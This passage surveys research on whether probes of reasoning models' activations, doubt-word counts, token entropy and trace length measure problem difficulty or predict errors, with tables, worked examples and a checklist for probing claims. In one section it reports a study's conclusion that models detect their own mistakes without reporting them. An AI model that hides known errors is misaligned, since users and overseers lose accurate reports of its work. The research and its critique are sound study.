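The closest work on activations concerns questions that have no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics questions. The probes became more accurate as the trace went on, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) distinguishes two directions in the activations, one for whether the model recognizes a problem as unsolvable and one for whether it says so, and finds that the response usually follows the second. A similar split could exist for open problems, but these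 probes can't reveal it. An unanswerable question has a flaw that a careful reader can find in the text, such as a missing condition, while a famous conjecture is usually well stated and has an answer that nobody knows yet.

The closest work on open problems does not examine activations. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model state its confidence on a list of 100 problems in geometric analysis before attempting them. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open at that point, the model solved 9. These outcomes are the kind of labels a probe needs, but the study compares them only with the model's stated confidence.

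The first obstacle to a probe study is that open problems lack difficulty labels. Even some problems with known answers lack them. In the comparison of reasoning and ordinary models, all 32 models failed every run of 43 programming problems and 30 mathematics problems, so the researchers assigned difficulty to those problems by convention. One could train a probe on solved problems and apply it to open ones, but the drop from DeepMath to MATH500 shows how much worse a probe can perform even between two sets of ordinary mathematics questions.

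The second obstacle is access to the model's weights, which fitting a probe requires. GPT-6 Astra resolved five conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős runs and left 56 unresolved. Those results give 280 pairs, enough for a rough AUROC, but only OpenAI could record the matching activations.

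## Checking that a difficulty probe measures difficulty

A probe that scores well on new problems can predict its label from activations, but it can do so for the wrong reasons. A probe trained to detect a failing line of reasoning may only detect that the problem is hard, or which dataset it came from. A probe may also read a real estimate of difficulty that the model never uses.

### Hard problems and failing attempts

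Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a set 90% of the time and each problem in the other half 10% of the time. Suppose also that every attempt at an easier problem gets a score of 1 and every attempt at a harder one gets 0. The score depends only on the problem, so it contains no information about how any particular attempt is going.

Its AUROC is the probability that it correctly ranks a random success and a random failure, with a tie counting as half a correct ranking. The success comes from the easy half with probability 0.9, and the failure from the hard half with probability 0.9.

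| Success from | Failure from | Probability | Ranking | Adds to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | Hard half | 0.81 | Correct | 0.81 |
| Easy half | Easy half | 0.09 | Tie | 0.045 |
| Hard half | Hard half | 0.09 | Tie | 0.045 |
| Hard half | Easy half | 0.01 | Wrong | 0 |

The total AUROC is 0.90, but within any one problem it is 0.50, because all attempts have the same score and every pair ties. Someone who saw only the 0.90 could easily conclude that the score detects failing attempts.

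In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut writes the relation between the two figures as

pooled AUROC = s × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − s) × (AUROC between problems)

where s is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. That share is usually tiny. With 100 problems like those in the example and 10 attempts at each, there are 250,000 pairs, of which only 900 come from a single problem, so s is 0.0036. In the standard design, with one attempt per problem, s is zero and the pooled AUROC is purely a comparison between problems. Researchers who use that design can still check whether the probe beats a baseline that uses only the question. With many attempts per problem, they can measure the within-problem AUROC directly.

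### The control applied to real traces

The difficulty-only score of 0.873 came from 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems. For 92% of the problems, the prediction was based on the success or failure of only one other attempt. Published probes on activations score between 0.79 and 0.95, so a predictor with no access to the question or the trace does as well as many of them.

Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, by Joey David, which had predicted success from the first four tokens of a trace with an AUROC of 0.84. The public data contained 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 problems from the MATH dataset. Bulut ran the saved text back through the model to recover the activations, and measured the within-problem AUROC on the 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

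| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled result matches the original study, but within a problem the probe does no better than chance. At four tokens, the 95% confidence interval for the within-problem figure is 0.466 to 0.527. The decline in the pooled column also suggests that the probe picks up information about the prompt rather than how the attempt is going. A probe that tracked the attempt should improve as the attempt goes on, whereas information about the prompt could well fade from the latest token's activations as the model writes.

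When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems, three were exceptions to the within-problem averages, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. A probe on early activations can therefore identify a failing attempt, but mostly on problems where the model rarely fails, and an open problem is unlikely to be one of those.

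Bulut also ran a pre-registered test of two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems. A baseline that used the problem's text, topic and difficulty level, along with the model's identity, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the movement of the activations, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so this test, with only 33 attempts, could have missed a useful improvement. The 22-problem result is much stronger evidence, though it covers only one model, one subject and the start of the trace.

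A second control in the same work tests apparent breakthroughs, where a model's chance of success jumps partway through a trace. Bulut cut traces at various points, sampled continuations of limited length, and compared them with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. Most jumps only marked the point where the rest of the solution fit within the token limit. Across 178 problem-model pairs, only one partial trace gave a chance of success that fresh attempts could not match. The experiment also shows how much a failure rate can depend on the length limit. Ministral-3 solved none of the harder problems from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12%. Difficulty labels based on short runs would not have distinguished between the two models' failures.

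### Probes at the end of a trace

By the end of a trace the model has an answer, so its activations could plausibly contain more information about whether the attempt worked. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models. Their probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the written trace, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78. After they removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe still scored 0.72 to 0.73. The activations therefore probably contain some information about the attempt itself, although adjusting statistically for difficulty is a weaker test than comparing attempts at the same problem.

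The probe's mistakes matter more for open problems. Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from many points in each wrong trace and sorted the traces by whether the model could still have recovered. For the 8B model, the probe gave a success probability of at least 0.5 to 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable throughout, and to 80% of those in which almost no continuation from any point succeeded. So the failures it missed most often included those on problems that seemed beyond the model.

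Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reported a higher AUROC, 0.95, for an error probe on Qwen2.5-3B, and concluded that models detect their own mistakes without reporting them. The paper also compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both. Wrong attempts had higher error scores in four non-reasoning models, though the difference was slight in one of them. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model, right attempts had higher error scores, but the difference was not significant.

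Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to select answers. For each problem, they generated 12 attempts with Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave the right answer on 62% of problems, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. They count these results among the evidence that the error signal has no causal role in the reasoning, but the probe could select good attempts without a causal signal if it distinguished them from bad attempts at the same problem. Its poor performance suggests that most of the 0.95 came from difficulty.

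Where within-problem information exists, it may be readable from the text itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe ranked 71% of 237 same-question pairs correctly, while a classifier based on the words of the same 48 tokens ranked 76% correctly.

### Format and source

A probe can also succeed by recognising where a question came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They switched off the model's long reasoning and saved its activations at the end of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

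Each type came from a single dataset, however, so a probe for "deductive" and a probe for "from LogiQA" have identical labels. The datasets differ in vocabulary and subject, and one has two answer options instead of four. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the activations from the source, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted its predictions and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

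Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation, but their experiment can't show that. Each reasoning type has its own source, so subtracting the effect of source also removes any average difference between the types, whatever caused it. A linear probe's accuracy would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove real signal too. Their result is best read as showing that this common design can't distinguish reasoning from format. It would have been more informative to remove only the effects of length and the number of options, or to use questions of all three types from one source.

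A difficulty probe can learn to recognize the source of a question when the easy and hard questions come from different contests. Ishraq and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of OlympiadBench, AMC and AIME problems, and found that twelve surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in its readings. High readings went with phrases such as "irreducible fraction" and "1000", and low ones with "compute" and "what is". AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and AIME problems often ask for a remainder after division by 1,000, so "1000" partly identifies the contest. But the probe's readings reflected more than vocabulary, since their correlation with reasoning length on held-out problems was 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.60 for a model based on word frequencies.

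Testing a probe on a new dataset is a simple check that can reveal whether it relies on format. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that uncertainty probes lost accuracy on other datasets for the same task, and lost more on other tasks. Probes that used features computed from the model's output probabilities lost less accuracy than probes that used raw activations.

This confound would be extreme for a probe meant to separate open problems from solved ones, since the solved problems would mostly come from contests and the open ones from research papers. The solved and open problems on Bloom's Erdős problems website are written in a similar style, so they would make a fairer test, although a model's training data may include solutions to the solved ones.

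### Information that the model may not use

Passing these checks shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations. The model may never use it, and steering can help test whether it does.

Ishraq and colleagues steered a model along their probe's direction as part of their entry to the contest on reworded problems. The organisers called an answer robust if no type of rewording lowered the model's accuracy by more than 0.10, and spurious if any type lowered it by 0.25 or more. Ishraq and colleagues averaged each model's activations over the whole prompt, fitted a ridge regression in every layer to predict reasoning length, and averaged the predictions. They then guessed that answers to easier problems would be more robust.

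On 34 labelled cases from four small reasoning models, the probe's difficulty score correctly predicted robustness 28 times. Predictions based on the length of the problem's text were right 24 times, and the best constant guess for each model was right 18 times. The probe's AUROC was 0.88 on these cases but 0.35 on 137 cases from the MATH dataset, where easier problems tended to be less robust. This is probably because one type of rewording decided most of the MATH labels, and the organisers had applied it to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. A probe can evidently measure difficulty quite well and still predict another outcome badly, because the link between difficulty and that outcome changes from one dataset to another.

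The pre-registered steering test used 60 problems. For each one, it shifted Qwen3.5-4B's layer 15 activations by two standard deviations along the difficulty direction at every token of the prompt.

| Push at layer 15 | Change in probe reading, layers 16–32 | Change in log reasoning length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward "hard" | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to +0.111) |
| Toward "easy" | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to +0.113) |
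| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to +0.167) |

The push affected the later layers, and the probe's predicted length rose by about 21% after the "hard" push and fell by about 17% after the "easy" one. The model's actual reasoning length did not measurably change. If it had changed as much as the predicted length, traces would have been 30–45% longer after the "hard" push than after the "easy" one. The observed difference was 0.1%, and the interval excludes anything above about 12%.

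This is good evidence against a strong, direct effect of that direction at that strength, but weaker evidence that the model ignores difficulty altogether. Ishraq and colleagues tried one direction in one layer, while their probe needed at least 20 directions to predict length well. Accuracy was 93–96% in every condition, so the test covers problems the model nearly always solves.

### When steering does change behaviour

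Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They averaged the activations for MATH problems at each difficulty level, subtracted the easiest level's average from each of the other four, and used the mean of the four differences as their direction. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, adding or subtracting 0.2 times this direction had the following effects on trace length and accuracy.

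| Model | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% | 6,998 tokens, 33.9% | 8,380 tokens, 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |

Subtracting the direction shortened the traces of all three models. Adding it lengthened them in two, but shortened them in the 14B model.

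The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Sheng and colleagues steered at every layer, so the changes added up through the network. Their direction was also the difference between average activations on easy and hard problems, so it matches how activations shift between the two. Regression weights may not match this shift, because a regression can give weight to one activation value just to cancel noise in another.

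The most important difference between the two studies is probably where they steered the model's activations. Ishraq and colleagues steered only at the prompt tokens, while Sheng and colleagues also steered at every token the model wrote, including the positions where it could end its reasoning. Subtracting the direction made the end-of-reasoning marker more likely, and adding it made the marker less likely.

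Evidence from another kind of steering supports this explanation. *VERS* (2026) reports that steering a model at each paragraph break reduced doubt, while random vectors of the same size did not. The tokens right after a steered break, about 1% of the total, changed in probability by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect all the other tokens only through stored activations, and those tokens changed very little. Steering only the prompt also has to work through stored activations, so Ishraq and colleagues might have seen no effect even if the model does use difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because Ishraq and colleagues altered every prompt token rather than a scattered 1%.

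Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning before they start. Their probes predict length from the prompt, with correlations above 0.8, but they steered the model throughout the trace, which can't show that an estimate made at the end of the prompt sets the length. They also report no comparison with random directions of the same size. Steering with their direction on the prompt alone, and comparing the effect with that of random directions, would give stronger evidence than either study does.

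*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the effect of raising a model's confidence also depended on timing. Raising it after the model had proposed an answer could shorten the response, but raising it too early made the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

Steering has been less successful at making answers correct. Lugoloobi and Russell raised accuracy in one small model by steering it toward "easy". When Yuan and colleagues steered away from their error direction, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, with no steady trend. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study on a synthetic search task, stronger steering along correctness directions changed more outcomes, improving some and worsening others.

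Researchers can also delete a direction to test whether the model relies on it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did this in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, and deleting the probes' directions had about the same effect as deleting random ones. The network may still use the information, however. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a newly trained probe could still read the property from the remaining directions after the deletion, so the model could have used those too.

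*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a more precise method, which splits the activations into many features and ranks them separately by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's output. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed the output far more often than deleting features that mattered only to the probe. A single probe can therefore mix information the model uses with information it doesn't.

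### A checklist for probing claims

- Check whose results set the difficulty label, and what token limit applied to the attempts.
- Look for a within-problem AUROC and the number of problems behind it. If there was only one attempt per problem, look for the gain over a question-only baseline, with its interval.
- Make sure that all attempts at a problem fell on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for AI agents and adds a baseline that uses only length.
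- Compare the probe with a classifier that reads the same text without the activations.
- Find out whether easy and hard problems came from the same source, and whether the probe works on a source it was not trained on.
- If the claim is that the model uses the information, look for a steering test with random directions of the same size, and note which layers and tokens the researchers changed.
- If they deleted a direction and nothing happened, check whether a newly trained probe could still read the property.

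## Measuring doubt in the written trace

Most people who use a reasoning model can't see its activations, but they can often read its trace, or at least a summary of it. Researchers estimate uncertainty from this text by counting words that express doubt. If they have the next-token probabilities, they can also track token entropy throughout the trace. They can count a trace's tokens even when the provider hides the text. On questions with known answers, all these signals separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well. The evidence is much weaker for questions that models rarely solve.

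### Lists of doubt words

The simplest method is to search the trace for words from a fixed list. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TrigReason*, built such a list to help decide when a small reasoning model should hand its work to a larger one. They started with 960 traces that DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote on problems from AIME 2024. They prompted larger models such as QwQ-32B to find the steps where the small model hesitated or got stuck, identified the frequent phrases, and manually selected those that consistently expressed hesitation.

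The final list has 20 entries. Some are hedges ("maybe", "perhaps", "or perhaps", "possibly", "might be", "could be", "debatable"). Others mark a change of direction ("wait", "hmm", "actually", "alternatively", "another possibility", "on the other hand", "let me reconsider", "now that I think about it"). The rest are statements of doubt or error ("not sure", "I'm not entirely sure", "I could be mistaken", "unless I'm wrong", "I think I made a mistake"). The larger model takes over after three consecutive steps that each contain an entry.

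A match shows that a phrase occurred, but not that it expresses doubt. "On the other hand" may introduce the second case of a routine proof, and "could be" may describe the values a variable can take.

Different word lists can also give very different results for the same trace. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, based their list on studies of how people hedge. It includes "probably", "mostly" and "should", but not "wait", "hmm" or "maybe". Leaving out "maybe" could matter a lot. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, looked for the high-entropy word whose count best predicted errors by OpenThinker2-32B. On seven of ten question sets that word was "maybe", with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.81. They chose the best word for each set knowing which of the model's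 answers were wrong, so these scores are slightly too high.

A list that suits one model may miss wording that another uses. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) compared a general list with lists tailored to each model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions, switching to the general list lowered the AUROC of the paper's doubt measure from 0.834 to 0.700. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it fell from 0.720 to 0.678.

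No list of words can find an error that the model makes without expressing doubt in words. Zhao and colleagues examined 160 attempts by small models at ten problems where larger models did much better, and found clearly wrong steps in 93 of the attempts. In 94.6% of the wrong steps, more than 85% of the tokens had a probability above about 0.95, compared with 38.1% of all steps. In one attempt, the model squared 1000√14 and got 1,400,000 instead of 14,000,000. The comparison probably exaggerates how much more confident the wrong steps were, because calculations mostly copy symbols from earlier lines and so have high token probabilities even when they are right. Comparing the wrong steps with correct calculations would be fairer.

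Doubt is even harder to detect in the final answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### The hedge-to-verify ratio

SELFDOUBT, the method of Pandey and colleagues, builds a separate word list for each model and also counts signs that the model checked its work. A model that writes "maybe" and then tests the idea may have resolved its doubt. The lists take four steps to build:

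1. Ask four language models, five times each, for 50 words that speakers use when they are uncertain and 50 that they use when testing an answer. Keep a word if at least three models each gave it in at least three runs.
2. Convert the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Drop the outliers and keep the ten most typical words of each kind. The hedging words include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the verifying words include "check", "recheck" and "prove".
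3. Collect 90 traces from the model under study, with no need to know which answers are right. Extract every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine traces.
4. Give each phrase g the score

Δ(g) = cos(g, verify) − cos(g, hedge)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the embedding of g and the average embedding of the ten words. Phrases with a high enough score go on the verifying list, those with a low enough score go on the hedging list, and the rest go on neither.

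Pandey and colleagues chose the cutoffs for each model by inspecting the scores, although they describe their approach as free of manual curation. When they multiplied the cutoffs by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the AUROC of the resulting ratio varied by 12.6 percentage points.

The hedge-to-verify ratio of a trace is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedging phrases and v the number of verifying phrases. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. Here is an invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or 10:

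> There are 16 multiples of 6 and 10 multiples of 10, so maybe the answer is 26. But that probably counts some numbers twice. The multiples of both are 30, 60 and 90, so perhaps it is 23. Let me check: 16 + 10 − 3 = 23.

The hedges are "maybe", "probably" and "perhaps", and the only verifying word is "check", so the ratio is 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Without the last sentence, the ratio would be 3. Adding "I will verify that" to the full text would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1, even if the model then stopped without checking anything more.

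The full score combines the ratio with V, the confidence that the model states when the prompt asks for it:

s = z(−HVR) + z(V)

The function z subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation to put both parts on the same scale. Suppose the model's ratios average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and its stated confidence averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it states a confidence of 0.90 for the invented trace, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, which is above average.

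Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on 300 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks), 300 from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). They had full traces from Qwen3 4B and 14B and from GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, but only the summaries that providers release for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Runs per question | Full traces | Summaries | All |
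|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 1 | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 1 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 1 | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.757 | 0.720 | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |

Semantic entropy groups the answers from ten runs by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. SELFDOUBT clearly outperformed it (p = 0.001) with about a tenth of the compute. SELFDOUBT also scored higher overall than a combination of length and stated confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant, and on summaries it scored slightly lower than the combination.

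A quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of these led to the right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. The absence of hedges was useless as a predictor of correctness for Gemini, which produced only seven such traces, four of them correct.

All of these comparisons are between different questions, so a good AUROC may reflect only how hard the questions are, as with the probes for failing attempts. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) comes closer to separating the attempt from the question, using a regression that adjusts for the puzzle, the model and the trace length. On one task, wrong attempts contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, but on a second task the difference was not significant.

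The ratio also depends somewhat on length. A trace with four hedges and one check scores 2. A trace twice as long, with hedges and checks at the same rates, has eight hedges and two checks and scores 2.67.

### Token entropy over the course of a trace

A word count uses only the tokens the model wrote, while entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracks uncertainty across the whole trace with three measures. The first two are the entropy at each token and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. If p is 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25 whether the remaining probability belongs to one other token or is spread over thousands, but the entropy is much higher when it is spread over thousands. The third measure estimates how much p would change if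 the model's weights were slightly different.

They applied each measure to the next token and to the model's eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They summarized each curve with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line through it, and how well that line fits. A logistic regression then used the 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. The test questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

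| Model | GSM8K, all 30 numbers | GSM8K, next-token entropy only | ProntoQA, all 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.657 |

Only the last two are reasoning models. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, the entropy curve alone did about as well as all 30 numbers. So did Self-Certainty (0.728), an existing method that averages the model's confidence over the whole trace, so the shape of the curve added little for that model. On ProntoQA, two of the ordinary models were close to guessing.

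Next-token uncertainty was higher throughout incorrect traces than correct ones, and it usually fell less as the trace went on. The straightness of the uncertainty curve was less consistently related to correctness. Correct traces mostly had straighter curves in Llama-3.1, but incorrect traces did in the reasoning models. The paper's discussion section says a steeper fall indicates a wrong answer, but its abstract and detailed results say the opposite.

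Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens, which they take as a sign that errors can be caught early. That score probably belongs to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only model above 0.8 on full traces. It is a non-reasoning model whose solutions to school problems are often not much longer than 300 tokens, so the result may be weak evidence that errors can be caught early in a trace of 20,000 tokens. The study also capped traces at about 2,000 tokens and dropped those that still had no answer, around 10% for the reasoning models. These may well have been the traces with the most doubt.

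A single peak in the uncertainty curve is hard to interpret. In one example, Qwen3 had to say how much more likely an event with a probability of 50% was than one with a probability of 25%. It considered both the difference and the ratio, chose the ratio and answered 200%, while the answer key had 25%. Uncertainty rose at the sentence where it made that choice, but the largest peaks came at the start of the trace and at the heading of the final answer, where they reflect formatting. The question is also ambiguous, and 200% is arguably a fair answer to it.

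Turning on a model's reasoning mode can reverse the relation between token probability and correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. High probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on. Applying a confidence rule from one mode to the other would therefore have meant trusting the wrong answers.

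### Trace length as a predictor of error

Measuring doubt by trace length requires neither a word list nor token probabilities. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested this measure on 500 questions from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. They set aside the questions with the longest outputs, as if to pass them to a human expert, and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Average output | Error rate, all questions | Effect of setting aside the longest outputs |
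|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 10,800 tokens | 2.8% | Below 1% after setting aside 7.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9,800 tokens | 5.8% | About 3% after setting aside 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2,200 tokens | 3.8% | No improvement |

Zellinger and Thomson suggest that OpenAI's methods for optimizing reasoning weakened the link in o3. That is possible, but o3 made only about 19 errors, too few to rule out a modest link.

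Making a model reason for longer often improves its accuracy, so the link between long traces and errors doesn't mean that writing more causes errors. Zellinger and Thomson compare this to a hospital that gives its strongest medicine to the sickest patients, who die more often than others even if the medicine helps them.

A trace's length is only a rough guide to whether its answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The study also lengthened traces without adding any information that should change the model's certainty. Some uncertainty scores still shifted, in directions that depended on how they combined the tokens. For example, a sum over tokens grows with length, while an average can fall.

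Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models on ten datasets. For OpenThinker2-32B, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.738 for a count of the 50 highest-entropy tokens and 0.744 for the probability of the whole output. Trace length and the high-entropy token count were strongly correlated, with a median correlation above 0.8 across datasets for two of the models. These signals therefore measure much of the same thing, and agreement between them shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

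One possible explanation for the link is that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training could teach a model to write longer answers when it is likely to fail. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with ordinary GRPO and with a version that removes this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with ordinary GRPO and 0.591 without the division, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

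One argument that trace length measures more than difficulty is that it still predicted OpenThinker2's errors among problems with the same difficulty level. But those levels came from GPT-4o's ratings, not from OpenThinker2's failure rate, so only repeated attempts at the same problem could settle whether the argument is right.

Althoubi's results from repeated attempts are discouraging. Eight models answered each question eight times, and Althoubi weighted the votes for each answer by various confidence signals. Weighting should have helped if a signal separated good attempts from bad ones at the same question, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighted vote picked a different answer only 1.5% of the time, and was right in 56.3% of those cases.

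Althoubi also disputes the claim by Devic and colleagues that reasoning training is what makes length informative. In open-ended mathematics, length was about equally informative with reasoning on and off. The highest AUROC for length in the study, 0.965, came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two studies to the answer format, multiple-choice or open-ended.

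Few tests cover 2026 models. Pandey and colleagues tested one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that length had an AUROC of 0.611 on BIG-Bench Hard, 0.772 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.793 on MMLU-Pro. They measured the length of the summary, so the length of the full trace might give a higher or lower AUROC. The result suggests that not every closed model behaves like o3. No published test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

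### Why hard problems take longer

Hard problems may just need more steps, but Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a further mechanism in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. They studied small recurrent models, which don't write out their reasoning as text. Such a model holds its draft solution in an internal state, a long list of numbers, which it updates repeatedly until the answer stops changing. The models solved Sudokus, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The one closest to a chatbot was Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters.

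For each puzzle, Lai and colleagues ran the same model from a 200 by 200 grid of starting states and counted the updates until the answer settled. Neighbouring starts took similar numbers of updates on easy puzzles, but on hard ones a tiny change in the start could multiply the number many times over. A map of the counts for hard puzzles had the fine, repeating detail of a fractal.

Basin entropy measures how much the number of updates varies between neighbouring starts. It is calculated by dividing the map into small boxes, finding the entropy of the update counts in each box, and averaging the results. If four neighbouring starts all take 5 updates, the entropy of their box is 0. If they take 5, 9, 14 and 40, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of updates, the study's main measure of difficulty. Some of this relation is expected, because higher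 update counts leave more room for variation.

The delays came from saddle points, states that attract the model from some directions and repel it in others, so the model slowed near them before moving on. When the researchers decoded these states, they found solutions that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route that ended at a wall.

An experiment by Lai and colleagues suggests that the saddle points form during training. They trained a small model to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, the model quickly settled on the nearest wrong solution. After about 150,000 steps, the wrong solutions became saddle points and accuracy jumped. The model could then leave a wrong solution, although it still spent time near it.

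The evidence from Lai and colleagues is too narrow to support their claim that hard problems inevitably cause such slowdowns in modern AI models. A large language model samples its tokens at random and may never settle into a stable state, although a trace that keeps returning to a nearly correct proof looks similar to these slowdowns. The study also excluded any map where fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final solution, or where more than 1% ran out of time. It can therefore help explain why a model takes longer on a hard puzzle that it solves consistently, but not why failed traces tend to be longer than successful ones. Some reasoning models even write less on the hardest puzzles.

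### Cost, access and unsolved problems

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt-word count | The trace or a summary | Almost none |
| SELFDOUBT | The same, plus 90 earlier traces and a prompt that asks for confidence | Almost none |
| Next-token entropy curve | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token | Small |
| All six curves of Grünefeld and colleagues | The model's weights | Extra passes through the model at every token |
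| Trace length | The number of tokens | None |

Pandey and colleagues note that commercial services don't release the probabilities of reasoning tokens, so for most leading models outsiders can measure only the words and length of the trace. The three curves about the eventual answer also require the finished answer, so nobody can use them to stop a trace early.

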